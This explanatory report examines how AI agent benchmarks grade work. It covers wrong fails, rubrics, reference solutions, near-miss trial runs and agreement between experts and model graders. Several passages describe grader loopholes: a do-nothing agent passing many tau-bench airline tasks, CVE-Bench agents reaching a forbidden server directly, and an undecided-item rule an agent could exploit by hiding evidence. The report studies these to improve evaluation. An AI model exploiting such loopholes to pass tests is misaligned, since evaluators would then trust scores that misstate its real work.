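A repeatable check can still reject good work, as the CAD grader did when it measured brackets exactly but accepted only one interpretation of their depth. Dong and colleagues estimated how often such wrong fails occur by re-judging 150 trials that five benchmarks had marked as failures. The benchmarks test computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop software much as a person would.

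The sample came from published trials with screenshots, spread across benchmarks and agents. Each trial received one of four labels:

- The agent really failed.
- The outcome met the task, but the checker rejected it.
- The task was broken.
- The evidence was unclear.

Two language models from different companies first labelled all 150 trials separately and, for real failures, recorded the cause. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the trials without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were all 74 trials on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 on which they had agreed. When the two groups agreed, their label stood, and a majority vote settled the rest. The other 46 trials kept the label that both models had given.

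By this method, 15.3% of the fails were wrong. The checker rejected valid work in 10.7% of the trials, and the task was broken in 4.7%. The intervals below for individual benchmarks are Wilson intervals, which Dong and colleagues also used for the total.

| Benchmark | Fails reviewed | Valid work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong fails | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
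| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 10–29% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 5–32% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–14% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% | 10–22% |

WebArena and AssistantBench have the same error rate for different reasons. In one WebArena task, the agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts, but the text matching rejected its answer. In AssistantBench, agents work on the open web, where they ran into search engines that no longer worked and tests meant to keep out bots. OSWorld had both kinds of fault, and one of its tasks was to report the battery percentage of a virtual computer that had no battery.

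WorkArena's clean record is less impressive than it looks. With no errors in *n* trials, the upper end of the Wilson interval is

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 24 trials, that is 3.84/27.84, or 13.8%. To put it another way, if one WorkArena fail in ten were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no wrong fails about 8% of the time (0.9²⁴). WorkArena checks fields in business records, which may well be easier to check than text answers because a field usually has few correct values, but a larger sample would have to confirm it.

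The labels are also uncertain, because re-judging a trial doesn't guarantee the correct verdict. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the 104 trials they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.59. The share of wrong fails among these trials ranges from 7.7% in one model's labels to 20.2% in one human group's labels. The trials included every case on which the models had disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary fails.

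Reviewers' findings also depend on the evidence they have. With screenshots, one model found 14 cases in which valid work had been rejected, and the other found ten. Without screenshots, they found eight and six. An audit that uses only text logs could therefore miss many of a checker's mistakes.

The audit covered only failed trials, so it can't estimate how often bad work passes. A checker that passed nearly everything could still score very well in such an audit, because the few fails it gave would probably be deserved. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave an audit of passes to future work.

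### Strict checks and loose checks

Relaxing a check to accept more valid alternatives usually lets in more bad work, and tightening it has the opposite effect. But a badly designed check can be too strict and too loose at once. Dong and colleagues found that WebArena's text matching rejected correct answers, while Zhu and colleagues found that it accepted answers with irrelevant material added. Changing how closely the text has to match would fix one problem and worsen the other. It is better to have the agent return its answer in a stated format, such as a list of titles, and compare the items.

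MKA's model grader also makes both kinds of error, even though the criteria state what to look for. Singh and colleagues compared its verdicts with the majority verdict of the three experts. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed, for example when the correct value appeared in the agent's work but the final answer was different. It failed 2.1% of the criteria that the experts had passed, often because it required exact wording where they accepted an equivalent.

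Small error rates like these add up when a pass requires many checks to succeed. If the grader wrongly fails each of the 71 criteria 2.1% of the time, independently, flawless work has only about a 22% chance of passing them all. Real errors probably cluster, which would raise that figure. Singh and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring the weighted share of criteria met instead of requiring all of them. If a benchmark must give a single pass or fail, its list of checks should be short and each check very reliable.

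Some requirements cannot be reduced to observable checks. *DuMateBench* (2026), which has agents produce office documents, uses programs to check some requirements, but not whether a report suits its audience or a presentation is visually coherent. A benchmark's author can always find something to count, such as headings, but an agent could pass that check with a useless report. It is better to have a grader judge such a requirement than to replace it with a check on something unimportant.

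### Grading the result or the steps

A grader can also check how the agent worked, for example whether it called the right tools in the right order. Anthropic generally advises against this, because agents often find valid methods that the benchmark's author didn't foresee. For the customer file, it makes no difference whether the agent writes a script or edits the rows by hand.

*LH-Bench* provides some evidence for this advice. OpenAI's Codex previewed its web pages in only 5 of 34 runs, while Google's Gemini CLI did so in all 30. Yet a domain expert who compared the finished pages without knowing which agent had made them clearly preferred Codex's. Previewing pages is a sensible habit, but it can be a poor pass/fail criterion, since requiring it would have failed most of Codex's runs. This was one expert's opinion on one type of work.

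Step checks can also pass bad work. CVE-Bench's search for the word SLEEP was effectively a step check, since it looked for a trace of the attack instead of evidence that the attack had worked.

Sometimes the step is part of what the client asked for. A refund looks the same in the database whether or not the agent first verified the customer's identity, but a company would care a great deal whether it did. Anthropic's example of a refund task requires both the identity check and the refund. Dong and colleagues similarly point out that when a task specifies a method, a grader that looks only at the result would give credit for a skill the agent never used.

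The two-way rule settles most of these cases. A grader should check a step only if the instruction, or a policy the agent can read, requires it. Where possible, the environment should record the step as part of the outcome. If the reservation or payment system stores the time of each identity check, the grader can confirm that the check came before the refund and ignore the agent's other steps.

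## Reference solutions and trial runs of the grader

The grader for the rewritten customer-file task is a program, so it can have bugs. Before any agent attempts the task, the task's author can test the grader on work already known to deserve a pass or a fail. Most benchmark makers start with a reference solution, which is known to work and should pass every check. Anthropic says a passing reference solution proves that the task is solvable and verifies that the graders are set up correctly.

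A grader that passes the reference solution may still be faulty. It might pass everything, or accept only an exact copy of that solution. *ContractBench* (2026) has 33 tasks in which agents call software services under time and rate limits. Its reference solutions passed on ten random versions of each task, 330 runs in all. From this, *ContractBench* draws the narrower conclusion that every task can be solved and that the grader accepts the intended behaviour.

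Whether a reference solution shows that a task is solvable depends on how the solution works. Bercovich warns about solutions that use information the agent doesn't have, such as one for an encryption task that already contains the key. If the task is to diagnose a fault, the solution should run commands to find the fault before fixing it. A solution that goes straight to the answer may show only that the task's author can pass.

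### Why every gold patch passes

In SWE-bench, the reference solution is the engineers' original fix, called the gold patch. The grader's tests came with that fix, so the fact that the gold patch passes them is only weak evidence that the tests are fair.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes graders automatically. To find out which existing graders were reliable enough to serve as a standard of comparison, they ran many of them on work of known quality. On 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the gold patch passed in all three runs. They also tested an empty patch and, on 131 tasks, the gold patch with one of its added lines removed. These bad patches failed every time on 138 of the 140 tasks, and the verdicts varied between runs on the other two.

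These results look excellent, but none of the patches was an alternative correct fix, so they can't show whether the tests would accept one. Zhang and colleagues also report that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. A test can reject a valid solution if it calls a function by the name the original engineers happened to choose.

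Bercovich often traces such tests to a grader that the task author wrote from their own solution instead of from the instruction. The solution and the grader are then both based on the author's reading of the task, so running the grader on the solution can't reveal that the reading is debatable. In the CAD study, every reference solution had to pass before grading began, but the grader still failed brackets that a practising engineer accepted.

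### A fuller set of trial runs

To find these faults, the author needs other kinds of work to grade. This set would suit the rewritten customer file:

| Trial run | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | pass | A broken check, a wrong stored answer or an environment in which the task can't be done |
| Second solution, by someone who saw only the instruction and the environment | pass | A requirement that is in the grader but missing from the instruction |
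| Valid variant: the right rows in another order | pass | A grader that compares the files line by line |
| Valid variant: quotation marks around the names | pass | A grader that compares characters instead of table values |
| Near miss: both of Ana Ruiz's rows kept | fail | No working check for duplicates |
| Near miss: Emma Lind missing | fail | No check that every customer is still there |
| Near miss: Ben Okafor's second phone number kept | fail | A grader that checks addresses but ignores the other values |
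| Near miss: an extra column added | fail | No check on the columns |
| Near miss: correct new file, but customers.csv overwritten | fail | No check on the original file |
| An agent that does nothing | fail | A grader that looks only for damage, or a file left over from an earlier run |

Each near miss breaks only one requirement. The seven-row and six-row files from the earlier example don't qualify because both fail two checks: they contain duplicates, and they include a row that isn't the first for its address. If the author accidentally deleted the duplicate check, the grader would still fail both files and nobody would notice. Ana's two rows are identical, so a file that keeps both fails only the duplicate check.

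Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into a formal test by deleting one check at a time and requiring at least one trial run to expose the deletion. For the customer file, the runs in the table would expose the loss of any check except the first, as long as the comparison of rows ignores extra columns. They would not expose the loss of the first check, which requires a readable file at the stated path, because the checks on the file's contents can't succeed without one.

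Trial runs can also show that the task's data are too easy. Suppose an agent's script converts every address to lower case, even though the instruction forbids changing any values. The script would still produce the correct file, because the first address for each customer is already in lower case. Swapping Chloe Martin's two rows would expose the mistake.

Trying variants can uncover vagueness that remains after the rewrite. For example, the instruction requires "the same three columns", but it isn't obvious whether a file with the phone numbers first should pass. An author who tries that variant has to decide, and can then add the answer to the instruction.

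The second solution takes the most effort because another person has to write it, and it is useful only if that person hasn't seen the tests or the reference solution. To check the grader with less effort, Bercovich suggests temporarily naming the method in the instruction, adding hints and running an agent. If the agent passes, the difficulty was in choosing the approach, but if it still fails, the grader needs a closer look. But this check can miss a gap in the original instruction because the hints may fill it.

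All trial runs should start from the same state as the agents' trials and go through the same grader, as in *Anchor* (2026), which builds tasks in the business software Odoo. If the folder isn't reset after the reference run, it could still contain a correct customers_clean.csv, and an agent that did nothing would pass.

### Doing nothing on τ-bench

Running the grader on an agent that does nothing takes the least effort of these trial runs, and it exposed one of the best-known faults in an agent benchmark. An agent that returned empty responses passed the 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks in which it should have refused a request. Zhu and colleagues found the same fault in 6% of the retail tasks.

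Later versions don't appear to have fixed this. In March 2026, *𝜏³-Bench* added a banking section and corrected many of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, says the changes resolved ambiguities, corrected wrong expected actions and tightened the evaluation criteria, but its announcement doesn't mention agents that do nothing.

Zhang and colleagues tested 146 airline and banking tasks, which they call τ²-bench. They seem to have used a version released after Sierra's corrections, since it includes banking tasks. On 24 airline tasks, the reference solution makes no change to the database, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. One of these tasks also requires certain information in the agent's messages, but an agent that does nothing gets full marks on the other 23.

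The official airline set has 50 tasks, according to *Divergent Paths* (2026). If Zhang and colleagues tested all of them, an agent that did nothing would score 46%. The two teams tested different versions and counted the tasks differently, so the 46% figure doesn't show that the fault has spread since 2025.

Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page, reports known faults in 24 of the original 50 tasks and links to a version that leaves them out. The matching number seems to be a coincidence. The page's examples of faults are wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. They don't include tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

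Requiring positive evidence, such as a reply telling the customer that the ticket can't be changed, would fix this. τ²-bench already has a model grader that can check statements about the conversation, but Zhang and colleagues found that no task counts those checks towards its result. Until that changes, anyone who reports an airline score should report the do-nothing score beside it. Subtracting the do-nothing score from the airline score wouldn't work, because a real agent can fail these tasks by making a change it should have refused.

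### What near misses reveal

*Back to Basics* tested its two graders, a program and a language model, on recordings of people completing its web tasks. Each of 183 recordings supplied three test cases: the full recording, which should pass; the same recording cut just before the last required step, with the final answer removed, which should fail; and an empty episode, which should also fail.

Both graders rejected every empty episode, and each accepted 6 of the 182 near misses (3.3%, 95% Wilson interval 1.5–7.0%). The model grader passed 97.8% of the full recordings, and the program grader passed all of them.

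The study used only recordings that the program had passed, so the program's perfect record is not evidence in its favour. The study started with 369 recordings, dropped 67 that were out of date and then dropped the 119 that the program rejected. Its explanations for the rejections are plausible (some early recordings had missed a form submission), but any valid recording that the program wrongly rejected would also have been dropped. Having a person review some of the 119 would show whether that happened.

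The near misses may also be easier to reject than they look. If a task asks for an answer, a grader can reject the shortened recording simply because the answer is missing. Across the constructed cases, the program was right 98.9% of the time and the model 98.2%, but both matched the human labeller on only about nine in ten of the agents' real trials. The review of those trials also found eight tasks with a wrong check or an unnecessary step. One check passed agents that joined a meeting without its passcode.

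Zhang and colleagues produced near misses for τ²-bench mechanically, by removing one step from the reference solution or slightly changing one value. The grader judged every trial run correctly on 89 of the 146 tasks. On 33 others, it failed the do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near miss. On average, it rejected 53% of the near misses for each of these 33 tasks, so an agent that skipped one required step would have roughly an even chance of passing.

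The τ²-bench grader never rejected a valid variant, but the variants differed from the reference solution only in harmless ways, such as an extra database lookup. They don't show whether the grader would accept a customer-service solution that used a different approach.

Near misses made mechanically also need human review, because some of them turn out to be correct. Zhang and colleagues made 133 altered outcomes for 33 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 by shortening the reference scripts or damaging their output files. The tests accepted 44 of these. On review, 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, in some cases because the removed lines had only printed a message. The tests should have rejected the other ten, which came from six tasks.

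The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' result for DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with handwritten checks. On 36 of 106 tasks, the grader gave full marks to a gold patch with one block of changes removed. They consider every such patch incomplete, but some of the removed blocks may have been harmless, so 36 could be too high. When they removed single lines instead, at least 18 of the 50 patches that still got full marks had lost only a comment or documentation.

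A model grader can make mistakes even on the reference solution. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, has a language model compare each answer with a list of factual claims. When Zhang and colleagues submitted the reference claims word for word, the grader accepted all of them on only 475 of 500 tasks. It changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given the same input twice, and rejected a correct paraphrase on 47. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, but it failed values 4% off on 100 tasks and passed values 6% off on 40.

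### Reference solutions on another machine

*ContractBench* credits Terminal-Bench for the rule that a task needs a passing reference solution before it can be added to the benchmark. Bercovich, who contributes to Terminal-Bench, describes a slightly looser rule that also allows a convincing argument that the task is solvable. He also expects the grader to run hundreds of times without crashing or timing out. To troubleshoot a task, contributors run its reference solution, inspect the environment and step through the tests. They can also turn an agent's log into an alternative solution and see where the grader rejects it.

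A reference solution that passed when its task was accepted may not pass in another set-up. When Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solutions for 66 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks in their own set-up, 22 failed, ten produced no verdict, and one couldn't be run because its environment couldn't be built. They attribute these failures to their set-up and don't count them as faults in the benchmark, which seems fair. But an agent tested there would have lost marks on half the tasks because of the set-up. Anyone running a benchmark should therefore run the reference solutions first, on the same machines and with the same time limits as the agents.

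### When no model ever passes

Anthropic gives no data for its rule that a task is probably broken if a frontier model fails it in all of 100 trials, and whether the rule holds depends on how hard the other tasks are. Suppose a share *b* of tasks is broken so badly that nobody can pass, and the model never passes a share *h* of the sound tasks. Then the chance that a task with no passes is broken is

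*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*h*)

If 5% of tasks are broken and the model fails every attempt at only 1% of the sound ones, a task with no passes has an 84% chance of being broken. If the model fails every attempt at half of the sound tasks, the chance falls to about 10%.

The rule therefore suits a benchmark that models have nearly mastered, or a company's tests of routine work, but not benchmarks designed to be too hard for current models. Zhang and colleagues report that frontier agents score below 1% on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, so the rule would count almost the whole tier as faulty. Zhu and colleagues word their version more carefully, treating constant failure as a warning sign on *easy* tasks.

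A grader may also be flawed if agents always pass. While testing CVE-Bench, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always succeeded at one type of attack. The agents were supposed to make the target website contact a forbidden server, but they could reach the server directly. Closing that route lowered their success rates by 10%.

Running more trials helps only up to a point. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 0.6% chance of failing 100 trials in a row, so 100 straight failures are fairly strong evidence against a success rate that high. But the task could still be either broken or one that the model can never do. Switching to another model may not help much, since models can share gaps in knowledge.

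The rule also misses many broken tasks. If the instruction omits a file path and the agent guesses it correctly in one trial out of ten, it will almost certainly pass at least once in 100 trials, even though the task is unfair in the other 90 or so.

Reading the failed trials is often more informative than counting them. Bercovich recommends running agents in batches of five and looking for what the failures have in common. If several agents give the same "wrong" answer, he considers it usually suspicious, because they may all have followed the instruction correctly. He also compares where agents fail with what the task's author said would be hard. If the author expected a difficult calculation but every agent failed on the output format, the task is hard for the wrong reason.

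When models keep failing a task, a person can check it by attempting it independently. If someone who has read only the instruction passes using the agent's tools, the task can be done, the instruction is sufficient for at least one competent reader, and the grader accepts work by someone other than its author. More model failures could not show any of this. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of customer service for emotional users, applied this check to selected tasks that its models had failed in every trial, and a person completed them.

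*τ-Emotion-Bench* validated its reference solutions by replaying them automatically, but it also had people review all 580 tasks, and 101 needed correction.

A person's failure at a task proves less than a success, but it can still reveal a fault if the grader rejected work that meets the instruction. If the person couldn't do the task either, the task may be broken or just very hard, and the author needs someone more expert. Such people are scarce for the hardest tasks, so it makes sense to save their time for tasks that no model has passed and where the author can't tell why from the failed trials.

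## Rubrics for work that needs judgement

Two good analysts will write different market reports from the same data, and a grader should accept both but reject a bad one. Benchmark makers either ask experts for one overall judgement of such work or split that judgement into a rubric of small yes/no criteria.

### One overall judgement

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, relied on overall judgements. Its tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts in the occupation saw the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked those pieces. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

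To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each expert's choice a score *H*, which was 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring a professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts is then

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

so opposite choices count as 0, and a tie against a preference counts as half. The experts averaged 70.8%. Two people who chose at random with the same overall preferences would reach at least 50%, so the experts covered at most about 42% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

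GDPval's experts often considered style, layout and relevance as well as correctness. An expert who cares most about accuracy and one who cares most about presentation can both judge consistently and still prefer different work. Careless task writing probably isn't the main reason the experts disagreed, because the tasks had gone through an average of five human reviews.

OpenAI's automated grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. That figure excludes 12 tasks it couldn't grade reliably, for example because they required internet access. The grader also agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models, which may mean that it was biased towards OpenAI's models.

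In these results, from October 2025, experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work they could easily tell from a professional's. Agents have improved a good deal since, so experts might now agree less often, unless the agents' work has become clearly better than the professionals'.

### Splitting the judgement into criteria

Suppose an agent has a folder of company records and the instruction "Write a report explaining why our online sales fell in March and what we should do about it." A rubric might include the criterion "The analysis is thorough." One expert could take this to mean a detailed breakdown of the figures, and another could take it to mean testing rival explanations. This invented rubric replaces it with six criteria and gives each a weight:

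| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. The report states the fall in money and as a percentage, and both match the sales file | 3 |
| 2. It shows how much of the fall came from each product line | 2 |
| 3. It identifies the three-day website outage in the incident log as a cause | 3 |
| 4. It checks at least one other explanation against the data | 2 |
| 5. Each recommendation addresses a cause for which the report gives evidence | 2 |
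| 6. It names at least one question that the data can't settle | 1 |

Experts should rarely disagree about the first three criteria. The fifth still needs judgement, but less than "thorough" does. A competent analyst would probably break down the fall by product without being told to, but might well leave out the open question, so the instruction should include that requirement.

The rewriting leaves out whatever the rubric's author didn't foresee. An analyst might discover that sales never fell and that the company had only changed how it records returns. That report would be the most useful one, but it would fail the third criterion. The rubric also doesn't measure how well the parts fit together. A report could meet all six criteria and still mention the outage only on page nine, where the client would miss it.

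*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, September 2026) found that a longer list of criteria doesn't solve this. Agents in BIABench analyse microscope images for 16 tasks rebuilt from published biology studies. Each run gets one score for its output files, which a program usually compares with the study's results, and another for the way the agent worked, which a model grader assesses with a rubric. The rubric has 105 yes/no items, of which 49 to 75 apply to any one run.

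A cell biologist applied the same rubric to 20 runs. The biologist's scores for the process barely correlated with the scores for the results (r = −0.03, 95% interval −0.48 to 0.31). Five runs that scored below 0.1 out of 1 for their results scored between 0.74 and 0.82 for their process. Giving some items more weight didn't help, because in nearly every run the agent had carried out and documented its analysis professionally, whether or not the answer was right.

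Twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Even so, a rubric that rewards only visible diligence is a poor substitute for one that checks the conclusion. When someone knows which findings a good report must contain, as with the website outage, the rubric should include them.

### Having experts review the rubric

Experts can also find faults in a rubric before anyone uses it. In October 2026, *OfficeTown* reported the largest such review among these benchmarks. A language model drafted the criteria, and a second model-based review checked them for errors, gaps and overlaps. OfficeTown's 71 experts then reviewed 32,274 criteria for 1,051 candidate tasks and recommended 3,842 changes, about 12 per 100 criteria. This figure isn't a disagreement rate, because the experts weren't judging agents' work.

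The experts also sorted criteria by importance. Failing a "critical" criterion makes the work essentially unusable, while "optional" criteria describe refinements. In the final benchmark, 3,156 of the 4,836 criteria (about two thirds) are critical and only eight are optional, so the label is little help to graders in deciding which failures matter most.

### How far experts agree on a criterion

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, includes independent verdicts from physicians. They read a conversation about health, a model's reply and one criterion, then marked whether the reply met the criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* analyses 60,896 of these verdicts, by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases.

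The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", they would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.37. For comparison, Singh and colleagues applied a version of GDPval's agreement measure to MKA's criteria and found 99.8% agreement between experts.

The gap between these benchmarks probably comes more from what the experts judged than from how careful they were. GDPval's experts compared whole pieces of work, while MKA's experts checked stated facts. Most of HealthBench's criteria concern what a good reply should do, such as ask for missing information or refer an emergency promptly enough.

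On HealthBench, physicians also disagreed most about borderline replies and mostly agreed about clearly good or clearly bad ones. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because the analysis used the same verdicts to measure both a reply's quality and the disagreement about it. Correcting for this weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

### Testing a model grader against experts

BIABench's grader, Claude Sonnet 5, gave the same verdict as the cell biologist on 87% of the 922 items that both decided, with a kappa of 0.67. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well.

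On critical items, agreement rose to 97% but kappa fell to 0.52, because the biologist had failed only eight of 221. The published figures are enough to reconstruct the table:

| | Biologist: pass | Biologist: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model grader: pass | 210 | 4 | 214 |
| Model grader: fail | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 213 | 8 | 221 |

As a grader, Claude Sonnet 5 passed four of the eight critical items that the biologist failed. It agreed with the biologist on critical items only slightly more often than a grader that passed every one, which would have agreed 96.4% of the time. With only eight failures in the sample, the true share of such failures it would catch could be anywhere from about 22% to 78%.

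Medical benchmarks often use a measure called macro-F1 to deal with skewed verdicts like these. For one verdict, F1 is twice the number of times both graders gave it, divided by the total number of times either gave it. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 for passes and F1 for fails. For BIABench's critical items,

F1 for fails = (2 × 4) / (7 + 8) = 0.53

F1 for passes = (2 × 210) / (214 + 213) = 0.98

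and macro-F1 is 0.76. The grader that passes everything would get 0.49. *ClinConsensus* (2026) uses macro-F1 because rare and common verdicts count equally.

On HealthBench, GPT-4.1's grades had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' grades, while the macro-F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the topic. *LiveMedBench* (2026) treats the macro-F1 between two physicians as a measure of grading difficulty, but a badly worded criterion would lower the figure just as a difficult medical question would.

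*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets a rule for accepting a model grader. Three senior physicians independently judged replies to 159 questions. The study compares each physician's judgements with a reference made from those of the other two, and a fourth physician decides the criteria on which those two disagree. This is a fairer way to score the physicians than comparing them only in pairs.

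The study accepts the model grader if its macro-F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% interval includes their average. Smaller samples give wider intervals, so a mediocre grader could pass the second test more easily in a small study. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed a stated minimum would avoid this.

The direction of a grader's errors also matters. On BIABench, the model grader passed 27% of the items that the biologist failed, but failed only 7% of those the biologist passed. It was most lenient about the choice and use of tools, where it passed half of the items that the biologist failed. The items in this category included whether the agent had chosen its settings by measurement. The model grader tended to accept the agent's account of what it had done.

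The biologist and the model had different evidence, which may explain some of the disagreement. The biologist could open every file a run produced, but not the original images, while the model received shortened text files and at most eight of the agent's figures. The biologist could decide 63% of the items that the model couldn't.

Koc, Washikar and colleagues tested their *ShellBench* grader in a similar way in November 2026. ShellBench has 100 everyday tasks for AI assistants, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. A model, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades 90 of them. It agreed with human annotators on 89.9% of 278 criterion verdicts (kappa 0.75). It passed 16% of the criteria that people failed (12 of 76) and failed 8% of the criteria that people passed (16 of 202).

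On safety criteria, such as not revealing private information, the annotators confirmed 81 of the grader's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. Seventeen fails is a small sample, but the low rate of confirmation gives some reason to doubt the finding that 15.7% of all runs failed a safety criterion. Koc and colleagues also regraded 40 unchanged submissions several times, and six received both a pass and a fail.

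### Combining the criteria into a verdict

The same criterion verdicts can lead to opposite results for the task. Suppose report A meets every criterion in the sales example except the third, so it misses the outage. Report B finds the outage but has no product breakdown, alternative explanation or open question. A scores 10 out of a total weight of 13, and B scores 8.

| Rule for passing | Report A | Report B |
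|---|---|---|
| Weighted score of at least 70% | pass (77%) | fail (62%) |
| Every criterion with weight 3 met | fail | pass |
| Every criterion met | fail | fail |

A weighted score gives credit for partial success, but a report can make up for missing the main cause by doing well on smaller points. Requiring a report to meet the most important criteria prevents that. A benchmark can also combine the two, for instance by requiring a report to meet every critical criterion and reach a minimum score on the rest.

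*OfficeTown* reports both a weighted score and the share of tasks on which an agent meets every required criterion. The two measures rank some models differently. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 50.7% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra 39.4%, but Terra had the higher weighted score, 76.1 against 67.5. Claude's weighted score counts 14 tasks as zero because the evaluation broke down. Without them it would be about 70, still below Terra's. Terra apparently came close to passing many of the tasks it failed.

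Weights can also depend on how finely the author splits the work. If one section of a report has ten criteria and another has two, a plain list gives the first section five times the influence of the second. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), in which agents reproduce machine-learning research, avoids this by arranging its criteria in a tree. Graders mark only the smallest criteria, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. If a section is worth a fifth of the total and a criterion is worth a quarter of that section, the criterion counts for 5% of the total, however many criteria the other sections have.

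As with MKA's long lists of criteria, small grading errors add up under an all-or-nothing rule. If a rubric has 20 criteria and the grader judges each one correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it judges all 20 correctly in

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

of runs. Flawless work would fail about one time in three. Work that misses exactly one criterion would pass only if the grader got that criterion wrong and the other 19 right, which happens about 1.4% of the time. Errors that are equally likely in both directions on each criterion therefore become mostly wrong fails on the task. To pass flawless work 95% of the time, the grader would need to be right about 99.7% of the time on each criterion.

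With equal weights and the same 2% error rate, the weighted score for flawless work would average 98%, usually within a few points.

ShellBench passes an attempt only if it meets every criterion, so a single criterion can greatly lower the pass rate. In its restaurant task, the assistant had to choose a venue and name the files that determined the budget and timing. It chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because the assistant didn't name the required files.

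Those sources were part of the request, so failing these attempts is fair. But the 28.6% pass rate would mislead a reader who wanted to know how often the assistant picks a suitable restaurant. Publishing the pass rate for each criterion would show how often it does that and how often it provides the sources.

Koc and colleagues also rescored the whole benchmark without its criteria on naming sources and spotting outdated information. Codex, one of five software frameworks they used to run the models, moved from fourth place to first. But the top four frameworks had been within 0.2 percentage points of one another, so a very small change could have reordered them.

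### When the grader can't decide

A rubric also needs a rule for criteria that the grader can't settle. In ShellBench, a run is "unresolved" if no criterion fails but the model grader finds at least one ambiguous. Koc and colleagues count an unresolved run as not passing.

This keeps doubtful work from raising an agent's score, but it also lowers the score when the fault may be the author's vague wording. It also groups ambiguous criteria with clear ones that can't be settled from the files. Reporting unresolved runs separately for each task would help the author find criteria that need rewriting.

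BIABench instead leaves undecided items out of the score and reports how many there were. This avoids penalising an agent for a badly written item, but an agent could gain by leaving no evidence of a step it did badly, since the item would then be left out. *OfficeTown* excludes criteria that don't apply and gives no credit for those the grader can't assess. That seems the best of the three rules, provided the rubric's author has checked that good work would leave the necessary evidence.

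### Poor wording or a difference of opinion

Two experts can read a criterion the same way and still disagree. For example, rewording the five-category rule in DMAIC-Bench would not have changed the minds of the practitioners who thought 4.82 was close enough.

One way to separate the causes of disagreement is to ask each expert to restate the criterion before explaining their verdict. Suppose two experts disagree about whether a recommendation in the sales report "addresses a cause for which the report gives evidence". If one accepts a coincidence in timing as evidence and the other wants a comparison with unaffected products, the criterion needs a definition of evidence. If they agree on the evidence but disagree about whether a discount is a sensible response to an outage, they have a professional difference of opinion.

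HealthBench offers some evidence on which cause is more common in medicine. In a separate process, physicians had labelled many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

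Disagreement was again higher where information was missing, but no higher than usual where the medicine itself was unsettled. If supplying the missing information lowered the disagreement rate in those cases to 13.2%, about 31% of the disagreements in this set would disappear.

That estimate may be too optimistic. Conversations with missing context are likely to be graded on whether the reply should have sought more information, and criteria on seeking context had the highest disagreement of any group on HealthBench, at 30.0%. Some of the difference may therefore come from the criteria rather than the missing context. The labels also describe whole conversations, while physicians judged one criterion at a time, so they could agree that a reply had acknowledged an unsettled question and still disagree about how to treat the patient.

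Most of the variation in the physicians' verdicts was specific to the case. Differences in the physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of it, and leaving out the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

Some disagreement between experts may arise because individual experts are inconsistent. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For one borderline diagnosis, atypia, they repeated their original verdict only 53% of the time. No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement there comes from settled opinions. Benchmark makers should check that experts give the same verdict when they judge a case again before describing a split as legitimate disagreement.

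### What to do with a split

If the wording caused the split, the author should rewrite the criterion and collect new verdicts. For other splits there are four main options, and none suits every case.

**Adjudication** sends the disputed item to another expert, such as the fourth physician in the clinical-reasoning study. It works well when someone has overlooked a fact, because the adjudicator can point to it. When two schools of thought disagree, though, the adjudicator only adds one more opinion, which becomes the official answer. The original verdicts should stay on record, or readers will think the experts agreed.

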